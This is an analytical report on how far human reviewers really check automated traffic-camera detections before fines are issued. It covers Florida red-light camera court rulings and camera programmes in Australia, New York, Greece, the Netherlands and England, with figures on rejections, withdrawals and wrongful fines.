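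The rules come from a questionnaire in which ATS describes situations and suggests how to handle them. The city of Aventura mostly picked from the company's suggestions and occasionally wrote its own. It told ATS to send officers any close call and any vehicle whose front tyres were behind the painted stop line when the light was red. ATS taught its staff "when in doubt, send it out". Events involving police, fire and other municipal vehicles also went to the officers.

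Some rules settled questions that call for an officer's judgment. The Act banned citations for drivers who turned right on red "in a careful and prudent manner" where such turns were legal. An officer at the roadside would have to judge whether a turn was careful. Aventura, however, instructed ATS to forward only cases in which the driver did not stop and was going faster than 15 miles an hour, so a speed sensor settled the question for slower drivers before any officer saw their cases.

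### The company as decision-maker

Eric Arem ignored a notice from the city of Hollywood, received a citation and asked for a trial. The county court dismissed the case because the city had handed too many tasks to ATS. The Fourth District Court of Appeal ruled for Arem in October 2014. CBS Miami's *Court Sides With Hollywood Motorist In Red-Light Camera Case* calls the ruling a "flip-flop" because the same court had decided the other way in April.

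Judge Mark Klingensmith wrote the October opinion in *City of Hollywood v. Arem* for a unanimous panel. He reasoned that only officers could issue citations, so only officers could decide whom to prosecute. Hollywood's contract required ATS to make "the initial determination" that an image met the city ordinance's requirements, and to stop processing any image that did not. The court concluded that the company decided which cases an officer saw, and that the officer "merely acquiesces" in its decision. According to *Respondent's Answer Brief on Jurisdiction* (Arslanian, 2015), which Arem's lawyer later filed, the court held that this made the citation void from the start, so it did not matter whether Arem had run the light.

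The opinion combined the objection that ATS controls which recordings an officer sees with the objection that the officer accepts recordings without examining them. Only the second problem could harm Arem, because when ATS wrongly holds back a recording, another driver escapes a fine. The first objection does not prove the second, since an officer can still study every case the company sends her.

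The ruling still had large effects. In Broward County, which includes Hollywood, two judges threw out tickets from nearly every city, according to the ABA Journal's *Two Florida judges dismiss 24,000 red-light camera tickets in one county*. The Florida Supreme Court declined to review the ruling in a one-paragraph order, *City of Hollywood vs. Eric Arem* (2015).

### The officer as decision-maker

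Luis Torres Jimenez turned right on red at an Aventura intersection where a sign prohibited it. He did not deny this, but a county judge followed *Arem* and dismissed his citation. Florida's Third District Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *State Ex Rel. City of Aventura v. Jimenez* (2016). Judge Thomas Logue, who wrote the opinion, agreed with the result in *Arem* but found the facts in Aventura very different.

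| | Hollywood, as described in *Arem* | Aventura, as described in *Jimenez* |
|---|---|---|
| ATS's task under the contract | Decide whether the image meets the ordinance's requirements | Decide whether to forward the image, holding back those that "clearly fail" to show an offence |
| City's sorting rules | The opinion does not discuss any | Detailed written rules, with doubtful cases going to the police |
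| Recordings held back | ATS may not have sent them to the city | Police can open them, and a sergeant periodically reads the reasons for holding them back |
| The officer's part | "Merely acquiesces" | One officer explained her decision in court, and officers accept 65 to 70 per cent of what they review |

Some of these differences may have been in the evidence rather than in how the cities worked. Wallace noted that nobody from ATS seems to have told the *Arem* court how its staff sorted the images, so the judges apparently relied on the wording of the contract. He also doubted that they had established as a fact that Hollywood's officers failed to review the images independently. Aventura's contract had once contained the same sentence as Hollywood's. The city replaced it in July 2010, just after the Act took effect, but that does not show that ATS staff began to sort images differently.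 Wallace's court, the Second District, therefore said that it disagreed with *Arem*.

The Florida Supreme Court resolved the conflict in *Jimenez v. State* in 2018 by interpreting the word "review". Jimenez argued that the word only allowed a company to check that images were complete and usable. Dictionary definitions ranged from viewing to examining critically, so the court looked at where the word appears in the Act. The sentence allowing a review comes straight after the two exceptions for right turns, and the justices inferred that the legislature expected an agent to look at what the driver had done as well as at the quality of the picture. A city's agent could therefore review images for any purpose "short of making the probable cause determination".

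Under the reading in *Jimenez*, the decision that mattered came when an officer found probable cause, whereas under *Arem* a company was already deciding whom to prosecute when it chose which images to pass on. The Supreme Court disapproved *Arem* to the extent that the two conflicted.

Jimenez also complained that other drivers might have escaped because ATS held back their images. The court answered that this was no different from an officer stopping one speeding driver and not another. The comparison is fair to Jimenez, since another driver's escape does not make him innocent. It is less convincing on who holds the power, because at the roadside an officer chooses whom to stop. Logue had pressed the city on this at the hearing in his own court. According to WFSU's *Appeals Courts Reach Different Decisions On Red Light Cameras* (2016), he gave the example of a driver turning right at ten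 miles an hour, whom ATS would put "in the non-prosecute box". The best answer is that Aventura had adopted the rule and could change it.

All seven justices agreed on the result but not on the reasoning. Justice Charles Canady, writing for himself and two colleagues, did not consider the details of the city's relationship with its vendor critical. His test was whether officers, rather than "employees of a vendor", issued the citations (WUSF, 2018).

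### What a click proves

The Third District had set four conditions. Contract terms, city rules and actual practice had to leave the company almost no discretion, and every close call had to go to the police. An officer had to make the actual decision, after "a full, professional review" for which she was responsible. The Supreme Court approved the Third District's decision, but its own, shorter holding requires written guidelines and a trained officer who determines whether there is probable cause. It does not mention a full review or set a standard for one.

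The case from Oldsmar shows how little proof of a review could be enough. Wallace describes testimony from only one witness, Debbie Duff, a manager at ATS. The lawyer for Tammy Vo Trinh, the driver, argued that there was no evidence that the deputy who signed the citation had done more than click. The Second District still ruled for the city, because the decision to issue a notice remained with its officers and the system could not send one until an officer had logged in and accepted the event. The Supreme Court approved that ruling too. The login and acceptance prove that an authorised person acted, but a deputy who accepted every event after a one-second glance would leave the same record. European courts give more weight to what the person actually did when they rule on nominal human decisions.

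Aventura's evidence was better. Each month ATS passed about 5,000 images to the police and held back about 3,000. At the acceptance rates in the record, officers would have approved between 3,250 and 3,500 and rejected at least 1,500. The Third District called their work "far from a mere rubber stamp", and these figures show that officers did not approve every image they received.

Rejection rates do not show how carefully officers examined the typical case. Aventura's rules required ATS to send officers every close call and every fire engine, and an officer can reject a fire engine at a glance, so a high rejection rate could come mostly from easy cases. It would be more useful to know how often officers rejected ordinary cars that seemed to have crossed the line on red, and better still to know how many of the accepted cases were wrong. Neither *Jimenez* opinion reports a check for wrongly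 accepted cases.

The two opinions also do not state how long officers spent on each case. The sergeant in charge testified that the city would be "overwhelmed" if it had to review everything. If each image in the count is one event with its own video, playing 5,000 videos once takes about 17 hours a month, and playing 8,000 takes about 27. Ten extra hours a month would hardly overwhelm a police department. At two minutes per event, the totals are about 167 and 267 hours, which makes the sergeant's complaint much more plausible. Either the officers spent far longer on each event than its video lasts, or the city gave them very little time for the job, and a judge could have asked which was true.

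Officer Jeanette Castro, who issued Jimenez's citation, gave the most detailed account of a review. Watching the video again in court, she pointed out that the light had been red for 5.7 seconds and that the car turned even though the intersection did not allow turns on red. Her account shows that she had good grounds for the citation, but like Judge Horne's assurance in *Loomis*, it came after the challenge and can't show how closely she had looked the first time. Jimenez's offence was also obvious, so his case was a poor test of whether a review would catch a mistake.

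Cities could cheaply collect better evidence of how officers review events. The software already links each acceptance to a named officer, and it could also record how long she had the event open. A supervisor could mix in some recordings that show no offence and count how many the officer accepts. Without such checks, the "when in doubt" rule is itself a risk, because it limits the company's discretion by sending doubtful cases to the officer, which protects drivers only if she looks at them properly.

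### Paying or contesting

A driver can contest a citation, and a judge can watch the same video and dismiss the case even if the officer approved it carelessly. A city can therefore argue that a careless click does little harm. This is a real safeguard when the mistake is visible, for instance when the car had crossed the line before the light changed. But the driver has to start the process, and it may not be worth the effort.

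In October 2014, FlaglerLive reported that a notice of violation cost $158 and that most people who received one paid it. After 60 days, an unpaid notice became a citation with a $264 fine and a court case. A driver who went to court instead of paying therefore risked another $106 to save $158. Before any court costs, the driver needed at least a 40 per cent chance of winning to save money on average, or about 78 per cent if attending also meant losing $100 in wages. Many innocent drivers would sensibly pay, so a city can infer little from a low number of successful challenges about how many false positives its officers accept.

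A hearing may also reveal little about the officer's review. In a case that Florida's Ninth Judicial Circuit Court considered, a motorist named Facella tried to make the argument that had succeeded in *Arem*. He was told that he could question the officer but could not go "within the guidelines", which apparently meant the arrangement between ATS and the county. The hearing officer then said he could ask, but that she would have to rule on any objection from the county's lawyer.

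Contesting a citation worked best when thousands of others had the same flaw. The same lawyer, Louis Arslanian, represented Arem, Trinh and Jimenez, and a single legal argument could affect every ticket a city had issued. A careless review, by contrast, may affect only one driver, and few people would hire a lawyer over $158. Even a driver who did would need to show that the officer had not really made a decision, and the city or ATS would hold any record of how long the review took.

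## Queensland and other Australian states: phone and seat-belt cameras

The number of camera cases that Florida's officers rejected became public because drivers went to court, while Queensland's state auditor published the equivalent figures. In Queensland, human reviewers reject most of what the image-recognition software flags. The auditor's figures do not measure how many drivers received undeserved fines. Western Australia's count of withdrawn fines does not measure this either, because the authorities cancelled some fines for reasons unrelated to misread photographs.

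### From 208 million assessments to 114,000 fines

Queensland introduced its phone and seat-belt cameras in July 2021. According to iTnews, the supplier is Acusensus, a listed company that signed a $27.4 million contract extension in December 2024. The vendor owns and manages the cameras and the software, and the state's Department of Transport and Main Roads manages the contract. The Queensland Audit Office describes the process, which has four stages:

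1. The software assesses each photograph for a possible phone or seat-belt offence and filters out those that are unlikely to show one.
2. An automatic tool crops the remaining photographs to hide irrelevant details, and an employee of the vendor checks each one.
3. Two employees of the Queensland Revenue Office, the state agency that administers fines, review every case the vendor refers to them and decide whether to issue a fine.
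4. A driver who thinks the fine is wrong can contest it in court.

The table gives the auditor's figures for 2024. The last column is calculated from them.

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the software | 208.4 million | |
| Checked by the vendor's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviewed by state employees | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | 83% |

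The software can assess one photograph for both a phone and a seat belt, so one car can count as two assessments. The final figure also includes fines that the state later withdrew.

The vendor's staff rejected about 95 per cent of what the software flagged, and the state's employees rejected 17 per cent of the rest. About four in every hundred flagged assessments ended in a fine. The high rejection rate is partly by design. The Queensland Audit Office says the large number of vendor checks lets people examine more of the software's results while its accuracy improves.

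Based on these figures, if the software had issued fines by itself in 2024 with the same settings, Queensland could have sent up to 2.7 million notices, nearly 24 times as many as it did. No state would do that without first making the filter stricter, but a stricter filter would miss more real offences. At the rejection rate reported for New South Wales, ending human checks there would add at least 15 seat-belt fines for every 85 that drivers now receive.

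### Why rejection rates do not measure wrongful fines

A reviewer who rejects many cases may still be approving the wrong ones. Suppose 110,000 of the 137,000 cases that reached Queensland's state employees showed real offences and the other 27,000 did not. This split is invented, but both columns below match the published totals.

| | Careful reviewers | Careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders fined | 110,000 | 95,000 |
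| Offenders let off | 0 | 15,000 |
| Innocent drivers fined | 4,000 | 19,000 |
| Innocent drivers cleared | 23,000 | 8,000 |
| **Fines issued** | **114,000** | **114,000** |
| **Share of cases rejected** | **17%** | **17%** |

The careless reviewers fine almost five times as many innocent drivers, yet the auditor's figures would be the same in both cases.

A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each of them wrongly accepts 10 out of every 100 photographs that show no offence. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only about one of the 100. If they both mistake a dark wallet for a phone in the same ten photographs, all ten drivers will get a fine. The second reviewer is also less useful if she knows the first has already approved the case. The Queensland Audit Office mentions two reviewers but does not explain whether they decide independently.

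The time reviewers spend on each photograph would also be informative. At ten seconds each, the vendor's 2.7 million checks would take 7,500 hours a year, roughly the work of four or five full-time employees. Ten seconds may be enough to see that a driver has both hands on the wheel, but not to tell a seat belt from a fold in a dark shirt.

The number of missed offences is even harder to estimate, because the software discarded about 205.7 million assessments. If one in a thousand of those involved an offence, the software missed about 206,000, which is more than the number of fines. A small error rate in the software could therefore affect road safety more than the reviewers' decisions do.

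The department's contract with the software vendor includes accuracy targets, and the department audits the software's results against human assessments every week. In Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025), Tony Guerrero, a director at the audit office, told a committee that the department feeds the findings back into the model to improve its accuracy. But the auditor's report gives no results from these checks, and agreement between the software and a person proves little if both misread the same photograph.

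The state could measure wrongful fines directly by having people outside the programme review the photographs from a random sample of fines, without telling them the original decisions. If they found 20 mistakes among 1,000 fines, the best estimate for 2024 would be about 2,300 wrongful fines, with a margin of error from about 1,300 to 3,300. The state could estimate missed offences by sampling discarded photographs in the same way, but that sample would need to be much larger because few discarded photographs show offences.

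### Victoria's looser filter

Victoria has a separate camera programme, run by the contractor Jenoptik Australia. The Victorian Auditor-General's Office (VAGO) examined it in *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026). Of every 1,000 vehicles photographed between July 2023 and September 2025, the software passed 147 to Jenoptik's staff. They passed 7 of those to the police, who issued fines for 6.

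A Jenoptik employee looks at each photograph first, and a team leader confirms that the camera session was valid, for example that the camera was in the right place. Two more employees then judge the photograph independently. If they disagree, a team leader decides, and if staff remain unsure, the police decide. Staff may also reject a photograph that is too unclear. Jenoptik gave the auditor a picture of a wallet as an example of something that could be mistaken for a phone.

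Victoria's software flags a much larger share of what it scans for human review than Queensland's does, yet the contractor's staff pass on about 5 per cent of flagged cases in both states. Victoria therefore fines about 6 in every 1,000 vehicles, while Queensland issues about 0.5 fines per 1,000 assessments. Even if every Queensland vehicle counted as two assessments, the state would be fining only about 1.1 in every 1,000 vehicles. Victoria's drivers may break these rules more often, Queensland's stricter software may miss more offences, or Victoria's reviewers may approve more doubtful cases, which would mean more wrongful fines. The published figures don't show which explanation is correct.

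VAGO concluded that the process reduces the risk of incorrect fines. This is a reasonable judgement about the procedure, but VAGO gave no estimate of how many incorrect fines remain. It also found that Victoria's justice department did not verify some of Jenoptik's self-reported performance data.

Privacy rules make it harder to look for offences the software missed. Victoria must delete rejected photographs within 24 hours, but the department or Jenoptik can keep those it needs for monitoring for up to six months. The department broke these rules in 2025 by keeping some photographs too long while it assessed the software's accuracy. Six months should be enough time to check a random sample, so the state can measure how many offences the software misses and still protect drivers' privacy.

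### The auditor's verdict on Queensland

The Queensland Audit Office approved of much of how the camera programme was run. An oversight board met regularly and kept records, responsibilities were clearly defined, and named people were in charge of particular risks. The auditor also credited the department with measures to protect privacy, review the software's results and improve the software over time.

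The auditor's main criticism was that the department had never carried out a full ethical risk assessment of the cameras. A state policy had required one since September 2024, a year before the auditor reported. The department had relied mainly on privacy assessments that predated the policy and covered some related matters, such as discrimination and accountability. It also had no central list of the AI systems it used. The auditor concluded that the department could not know whether it had identified all the ethical risks.

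The audit's findings on governance were not entirely consistent. The report described the programme's arrangements as "well positioned" to oversee ethical risks, but called for the department to confirm that they worked. A month later, Auditor-General Rachel Vagg told the parliamentary committee that the department had not established adequate governance arrangements over the system.

James Lister, the committee's chair, gave an example of a problem that the missing risk assessment might have caught. When the seat-belt cameras were introduced, constituents with medical reasons for not wearing a belt came to him with fines. One had kept a doctor's letter in his glove box for 38 years, and it had always satisfied the police officers who stopped him. A camera cannot check the letter, and the state had apparently also begun to require a new form. These drivers may have been legally allowed to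 drive without a belt, although another committee member had described transport law as "very black and white".

Vagg replied that agencies should assess the effect on the people concerned whenever a process changes, whether or not the change involves AI. She referred the question about medical exemptions to the department.

The department accepted the auditor's recommendations and promised to complete an ethical risk assessment of the cameras by 31 December 2025 and to bring all its AI systems under central oversight by early 2027. These steps could reveal problems like the medical letters, but they would not produce an estimate of wrongful fines unless the department also checked a sample.

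### Double demerit points by mistake

In Queensland's best-documented camera error, the state wrongly gave 1,842 drivers double demerit points between November 2021 and August 2023. Drivers who accumulate too many of these penalty points can lose their licences. Information Age reported that the cameras had detected passengers without seat belts. Queensland doubles the points for drivers caught committing a phone or seat-belt offence twice within a year, and the error arose because the system applied this rule where it should not have, not because of image recognition.

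The transport minister, Mark Bailey, said that the state had recorded all the offences correctly and that the fines were right. He said the fault lay "solely in the application of double demerit points in specific circumstances". By his account, the mistake was in how the state's system administered the rule, not in the rule itself or the recognition software. Bailey gave this explanation when he announced an independent review, before anyone outside the government had tested it.

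The extra points led to licence suspensions for 121 drivers, good behaviour bonds for 632, and bans on driving in Queensland for 11 with interstate or overseas licences. These drivers were about 41 per cent of those affected.

More careful reviewers would not have prevented this error, because they decide whether a photograph shows an offence and do not check how the system calculates the points. A court challenge was also unlikely to expose it quickly, because a driver who knew that her passenger had been unbelted had no reason to dispute the photograph and might not have known that the points were wrong. The error lasted 22 months. Bailey apologised and promised to reverse the points, but this could not undo any suspension a driver had already served.

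### Withdrawn fines in Western Australia

Western Australia began issuing fines from its new cameras on 8 October 2025. The road safety minister, Reece Whitby, said two separate reviewers looked at the images before the state issued a fine (WhichCar, *Incredible $13million in fines issued after first month of AI road-safety cameras*). Thousands of drivers still asked for a further review.

| | Number | Share of all seat-belt fines |
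|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt fines issued | 53,890 | 100% |
| Fines that drivers challenged | 3,381 | 6.3% |
| Fines withdrawn | 2,043 | 3.8% |

Bunch reports in *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal* that Whitby pointed out the state had withdrawn less than 4 per cent of the fines and said "the vast majority of fines are accurate". But about 94 per cent of the fines had gone unchallenged, so the withdrawal rate does not show how many were accurate. Among the drivers who did complain, 60 per cent succeeded. Drivers with a good case are the most likely to complain, so it would also be wrong to apply that rate to all the fines, which would imply that more than 32,000 were bad.

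The 3.8 per cent also covers different kinds of withdrawal. One is mistaken detection, where the belt was on properly but the software and both reviewers misread the photograph. Information Age mentions such a case elsewhere, in which a camera system penalised an Indian priest whose long beard hid his seat belt.

Fines have also been withdrawn out of leniency. Whitby said that Western Australia had waived fines for people caught several times "in quick succession", before they knew that the cameras had detected them (Smy, *State waives over $1 million in fines from AI-assisted road safety cameras*). Net FM's *Millions of dollars in AI camera fines wiped* describes the case of Steven Shaw, a Perth driver who faced more than $2,000 in fines and 20 demerit points after the cameras caught his passenger wearing her seat belt improperly four times in two months. The transport department withdrew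 all but the first fine, which he still planned to contest in court. The withdrawals spared him repeated punishment for something he could have corrected after the first notice, and do not suggest that the cameras had misread her belt.

Passengers account for many of the disputes. Authorities issued 10,285 seat-belt fines in the first month, and the WA Government's *Safety cameras catch WA's dangerous drivers* notes that many went to drivers whose passenger was wearing a belt incorrectly. Whitby insisted that the law had always made drivers responsible for their passengers' belts, but he also expressed some sympathy for drivers, who need to watch the road.

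WhichCar reported that by September 2026 the police had dropped hundreds of seat-belt fines because they struggled to prove that drivers knew their passengers were not properly belted. Some drivers described a child who briefly put the sash under an arm, or a belt that slipped while a passenger reached for something. Even if the photograph is accurate and the reviewer reads it correctly, the driver may have a defence in such cases, because neither the software nor the reviewer can determine from the photograph what the driver knew.

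That report put the total at more than 81,000 seat-belt fines, of which about 5,700, or 7 per cent, had been overturned. The April figure of 3.8 per cent left out challenges that the department had not yet decided, and reviews can take up to 20 business days, according to 4X4 Australia. More drivers may also have complained after hearing that others had succeeded. The rise therefore does not necessarily mean that the cameras or the reviewers had got worse.

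The government could clear up much of this by recording a reason for every withdrawal. In *AI Camera Fines Dropped*, Freeman (2026) says she asked the police minister how many cases prosecutors had abandoned and why, and that he declined to give a number because of "the complexity of the question". Julie Freeman is the opposition's road safety spokeswoman and has a political interest in making the programme look bad. Her question is still reasonable, since the state needs to know whether to retrain its reviewers, change the software or clarify the law on passengers.

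Press figures on cancelled fines in New South Wales cannot fill the gap, because no official source shows which offences and which reasons for cancellation they cover.

### Disputing the photograph

If a photograph is ambiguous, the outcome in court may depend on who has to prove what. Suppose a magistrate thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the object in a driver's hand is a phone. She should acquit if the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that it is a phone, but convict if the law presumes that it is and the driver must show that it was probably something else.

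Ian Faulks warned of a presumption of this kind before New South Wales launched its cameras. Avinash Singh, a traffic lawyer, describes the position more favourably for drivers in WhichCar's *Drivers urged to challenge AI camera fines as accuracy concerns grow*. He says drivers can go to court instead of paying, where a lawyer can argue that the prosecution has not proved beyond reasonable doubt that the image shows a phone. Singh was speaking about camera fines in general, so an individual state could still have a special presumption. He also says the software has mistaken wallets, glasses cases and battery packs for phones. He defends drivers for a living and mostly meets those who dispute their fines, so his experience cannot show how common such mistakes are.

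In Western Australia a driver can first ask the transport department for a review, which is easier than going to court. If the case reaches court, the difficulty of proving what the driver knew helps the defence when the charge concerns a passenger's belt, but not when the driver is accused of holding a phone, because a driver is unlikely to be unaware of doing so.

Queensland's drivers can also go to court, but those with a medical exemption may need the right form as well as a good reason. In Victoria, the police bear the cost and risk of going to court when a driver contests a fine. VAGO considers this an incentive for police to decide carefully in the first place. The incentive is weak if few drivers go to court, and the size of the fine affects how many do.

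4X4 Australia lists penalties of $395 in Victoria, from $550 for a seat-belt offence in Western Australia, and above $1,200 in Queensland. Suppose contesting a fine in court costs a driver $500 in lost wages and legal fees that she cannot recover. In Victoria she would lose money even if she won. To break even, she would need about a 91 per cent chance of winning in Western Australia and about 42 per cent in Queensland. Demerit points give her another reason to contest the fine, especially if she is close to losing her licence. Two states with equally accurate cameras could therefore have very different numbers of challenges, and so of cancelled fines.

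Drivers who pay a fine promptly may not benefit if someone else later discovers a mistake. In the Australian Capital Territory, officials realised in 2026 that a legal document authorising the cameras covered phones but did not mention seat belts. This cast doubt on about 13,000 fines. Access Canberra, the agency responsible, said the doubt was about whether a court could admit the photographs as evidence, not whether they were correct. Drivers could dispute a fine or ask the agency to withdraw it, although courts had upheld all 20 contested seat-belt cases. About 6,500 people had already paid. The agency considers their cases settled, and their demerit points still apply.

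## New York, Greece, the Netherlands and England: wrong camera fines

Drivers in New York, Greece, the Netherlands and England have received camera fines for offences they did not commit, although in each place a person was supposed to check the evidence. Careful review of the photographs would have caught some of these errors, but not those where the photograph did not show the fact that cleared the driver.

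| Error | Could the picture reveal it? | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| New York: tickets for cars in legal parking spaces | Yes, at least in some cases | An attentive reviewer or a correct map |
| New York: fines during a warning period | No | An automatic check of the date |
| Greece: an unbelted "passenger" in an empty seat | Yes | An attentive reviewer |
| Greece: speeding cases that relied on average speed | No | A legal check before the cameras went live |
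| Netherlands: a disabled driver's parking card out of view | No | A visit to the car or a digital permit |
| Netherlands: a driver who had stopped to unload | Rarely | A visit to the car |
| England: a camera enforcing an outdated speed limit | No | A comparison with the sign's records |

### Legal parking spaces in New York

New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA) mounts cameras behind the windscreens of its buses to catch drivers who block bus lanes. The supplier, Hayden AI, uses image recognition to find vehicles stopped in the wrong place. According to the MTA's *Automated Camera Enforcement*, a city employee reviews each violation for accuracy before the city issues it.

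In 2024 the system wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles on two routes, the M79 and the Bx35. NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations* describes two faults in how the system had been set up:

- The software did not recognise the legal parking zones that interrupt the M79's bus lane. More than 870 tickets went to drivers who had parked legally.
- The software sent fines on both routes during a 60-day period when drivers should have received only warnings. This accounts for the other 3,000 or so.

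The MTA says reviewers receive a video, still images, the number plate, the location and the time. That should have been enough for them to see that at least some of the cars were legally parked. The photograph on Johnatan Cuji's summons showed his car in a legal space, just short of the line where the bus lane began.

The other 3,000 drivers may well have blocked the lane, but a reviewer would have needed a list of dates, as well as the video, to see that a route was still in its warning period. On the M79, that period began on 30 September, according to an MTA announcement, so a fine for blocking the lane on 15 October was wrong even if the picture was clear. The software could also have been set to send no fines until the warning period ended.

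The city's Department of Transportation would not explain how its reviewers missed the errors, or say how many people do this work. The city's cameras of all kinds issue more than 40,000 violations a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take about 42 people working eight hours without a break. At five seconds each, about seven people could do it, but they would have little time to notice where a painted line ended. The reviewers may instead have seen the line and trusted the software anyway, which would be automation bias. Without an explanation from the city, outsiders can't tell whether the cause was automation bias or rubber-stamping.

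George Han, a Manhattan dermatologist, received about a dozen wrong tickets. Rose (2025) reports in *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers* that he contested them in court with little success, and that he received letters of apology only after a television station covered his case. The MTA then cancelled all the wrong tickets, promised refunds and corrected the settings. Fines start at $50 and rise by $50 each time to a maximum of $250, so five wrong tickets at one kerb would cost $750.

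Hayden AI's Charley Territo told Rose that the problems "had nothing to do with the AI or the technology". He is probably right about the image recognition, which seems to have located the cars correctly. But the city relied on the whole system, including its map and calendar. The MTA requires two buses to observe a vehicle before it receives a violation. This helps to distinguish a parked car from one that has paused, but it doesn't catch an error in a map that both buses use.

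Rutgers CUPR's *Human review, responsibility should be the 'core feature' of AI solutions* mentions $110 tickets for legally parked cars in Alameda, California, where, as in New York, the transit agency claimed that staff reviewed the cases.

### The empty seat in Athens

In January 2026, Greece began testing eight cameras around Athens meant to detect drivers who run red lights, speed, use a phone or don't wear a seat belt. By July the authorities had confirmed about 4,000 fines, according to *Έξυπνες κάμερες* (Παπαδομανωλάκης, 2026). The best-known complaint, reported in Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts*, is that drivers were fined for unbelted passengers when the seats were empty. However, the Greek press reports do not show that an officer approved any such fine.

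Two articles in the Athens newspaper Τα Νέα differ on when a person checks the camera images. In *Ο συνοδηγός που δεν φορούσε ζώνη, δεν... υπήρχε καν* (2026), senior police officers, speaking anonymously, said that teams now re-examine the images before notices go out. They said their investigation had found that the "unbelted" passenger was not there. Ten days later, *Οι έξυπνες κάμερες κυκλοφορίας δεν είναι και... τόσο έξυπνες* (2026) reported that the driver gets a notice first and can object, and that the police examine the images and confirm the offence afterwards. In this account, a driver did receive a notice about an empty seat.

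Both accounts could be true if the police began checking in advance only after the first notices had gone out. The officers' word "now" suggests this, as does an undated article, Flash's *Διαψεύδει η ΕΛΑΣ για τις κλήσεις με τις έξυπνες κάμερες*, in which police sources said that the force had so far played no part in processing the cameras' violations. The empty seat is therefore good evidence of a bad detection, and perhaps of a notice that nobody had reviewed, but it doesn't show that an officer looked at an empty seat and confirmed a fine.

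An unreviewed notice still causes trouble for a driver who is later cleared. Another driver had to lodge an objection and visit the police to see a photograph that supposedly showed him on the phone. He was scratching his ear, and the police cancelled the case.

The anonymous officers also said that one traffic police unit had received about 13,000 cases between early April and mid-May and had managed to check 5,500 of them.

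| Result of the police check | Cases |
|---|---|
| Rejected because the law does not provide for average-speed fines | 3,800 |
| Rejected as wrong detections of phones, seat belts and similar offences | 1,300 |
| Upheld | 400 |
| **Total** | **5,500** |

The officers called up to 95 per cent of the initial detections faulty, but most of these rejections were unrelated to image recognition. The 3,800 speeding cases would have been invalid even if every measurement had been correct. The officers upheld just under a quarter of the other 1,700 cases. Carscoops warns that these figures were leaked, and the police have not published them.

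The official figures look much better. Carscoops, citing the state broadcaster ERT, reports 2,453 confirmed fines between late March and late May. Drivers filed 420 objections and won 52, mostly because of medical emergencies. But the official figures include only confirmed fines, while the leaked ones cover everything the software flagged. If both are accurate, the police removed most of the software's mistakes, and the government is crediting the cameras for work the officers did.

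Some photographs are too unclear for even an attentive reviewer to judge. One driver told reporters that he had been wearing his seat belt, but two thirds of the photograph was too dark to show it. According to Τα Νέα, he faced a €350 fine and a month without his licence. If he described the photograph correctly, the reviewer should have rejected it as unclear, as Victoria's reviewers can.

The senior officers doubted that such checks could continue once Greece had hundreds of cameras, with 388 planned. If each produced as many cases as the first eight did on average, the unit would have about 630,000 cases in six weeks instead of 13,000. If the checked cases were typical, switching off the average-speed function would remove roughly two thirds of these, leaving about 195,000.

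### What a passing camera misses in the Netherlands

At least 40 Dutch municipalities use camera cars to check whether drivers have paid for parking. The national data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, studied nine of these municipalities in *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026). The camera car reads each number plate and looks it up in a national register of parking rights. If it finds no payment or permit, it sends photographs to a person, who decides whether to impose a fine.

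The reviewer usually works in an office. Four or five of the nine municipalities decide every case there (the study's text and annex give different counts). The others send an officer to the car, either always or when the picture is unclear. Office reviewers see several photographs and the plate number, and often the car's make, colour and history of fines. They have no official time limit, but the authority cites a news report that they judge dozens of images a minute, which would mean two and a half seconds per image at a rate of 24 a minute.

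Spending more time on a photograph would not reveal a fact that it leaves out. A disabled driver's parking card sits behind the windscreen, where a passing camera may not capture it. The card belongs to a person, not a car, so the register does not normally link it to a number plate. A driver who has stopped to unload looks much like one who has parked, since a few still images may not show anybody carrying boxes. An officer on foot could walk round the car, look for the card or wait to see whether somebody came back.

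Other errors begin in the municipality's records. One resident reported a new number plate, but the municipality did not store the change properly. The resident received nine wrong fines and had their vehicle clamped, although every photograph may have been accurate.

The authority's national estimates are as follows:

| | Per year |
|---|---|
| Scans | 250 to 375 million |
| Fines | 3 to 5 million |
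| Objections | 500,000 to 750,000 |
| Successful objections | 300,000 to 450,000 |

About 60 per cent of objections therefore succeed, and these make up nearly 10 per cent of all fines. Some people who are wrongly fined never object, so the authority estimates that more than 10 per cent of fines are wrong. DutchNews' *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026) reports that the authority puts the total at 500,000 wrong fines a year. This is 10 per cent of the highest estimate of all fines, while 10 per cent of the lowest would be 300,000.

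These numbers are rough because the authority extrapolated them from the nine municipalities to the 40 largest by population. Some municipalities also counted fines cancelled for other reasons as successful objections, which makes the error rate look too high. The authority acknowledges that only a sample of uncontested fines would show how many of those are wrong. It also concludes that camera cars have sharply increased the share of wrong fines. This is hard to accept, because the authority writes in an earlier chapter that the data do not allow a comparison with enforcement on foot.

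The magazine LINDA. reports figures from the broadcaster NOS showing that 75 per cent of objections succeeded in Utrecht and Rotterdam, 66 per cent in Amsterdam and 37 per cent in The Hague. The Hague may make fewer mistakes, or it may judge objections more strictly.

In an example from the authority, 1,000 scans lead to 11 fines, of which 2 are wrong. About 18 per cent of the fines are therefore wrong, a share statisticians call the false discovery rate. A municipality could still think the system almost flawless, because only 0.2 per cent of the scanned cars receive a wrong fine, but the false discovery rate matters more to someone who has just been fined.

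### An outdated speed limit in England

On some English motorways and major A-roads, electronic signs change the speed limit to suit the traffic, and cameras enforce the current limit. A camera upgrade that began in 2019 caused an occasional delay between the signs and the cameras. National Highways, the government company that runs these roads, disclosed the fault in *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025).

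Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding* gives the example of a sign that has changed to 60 mph while the camera still enforces 40. If a driver passes at 55, the photograph shows her car and the record shows 55 in a 40 limit, so an officer who checks both will find an offence. In other cases, drivers had too little time to respond to a new limit before the camera caught them.

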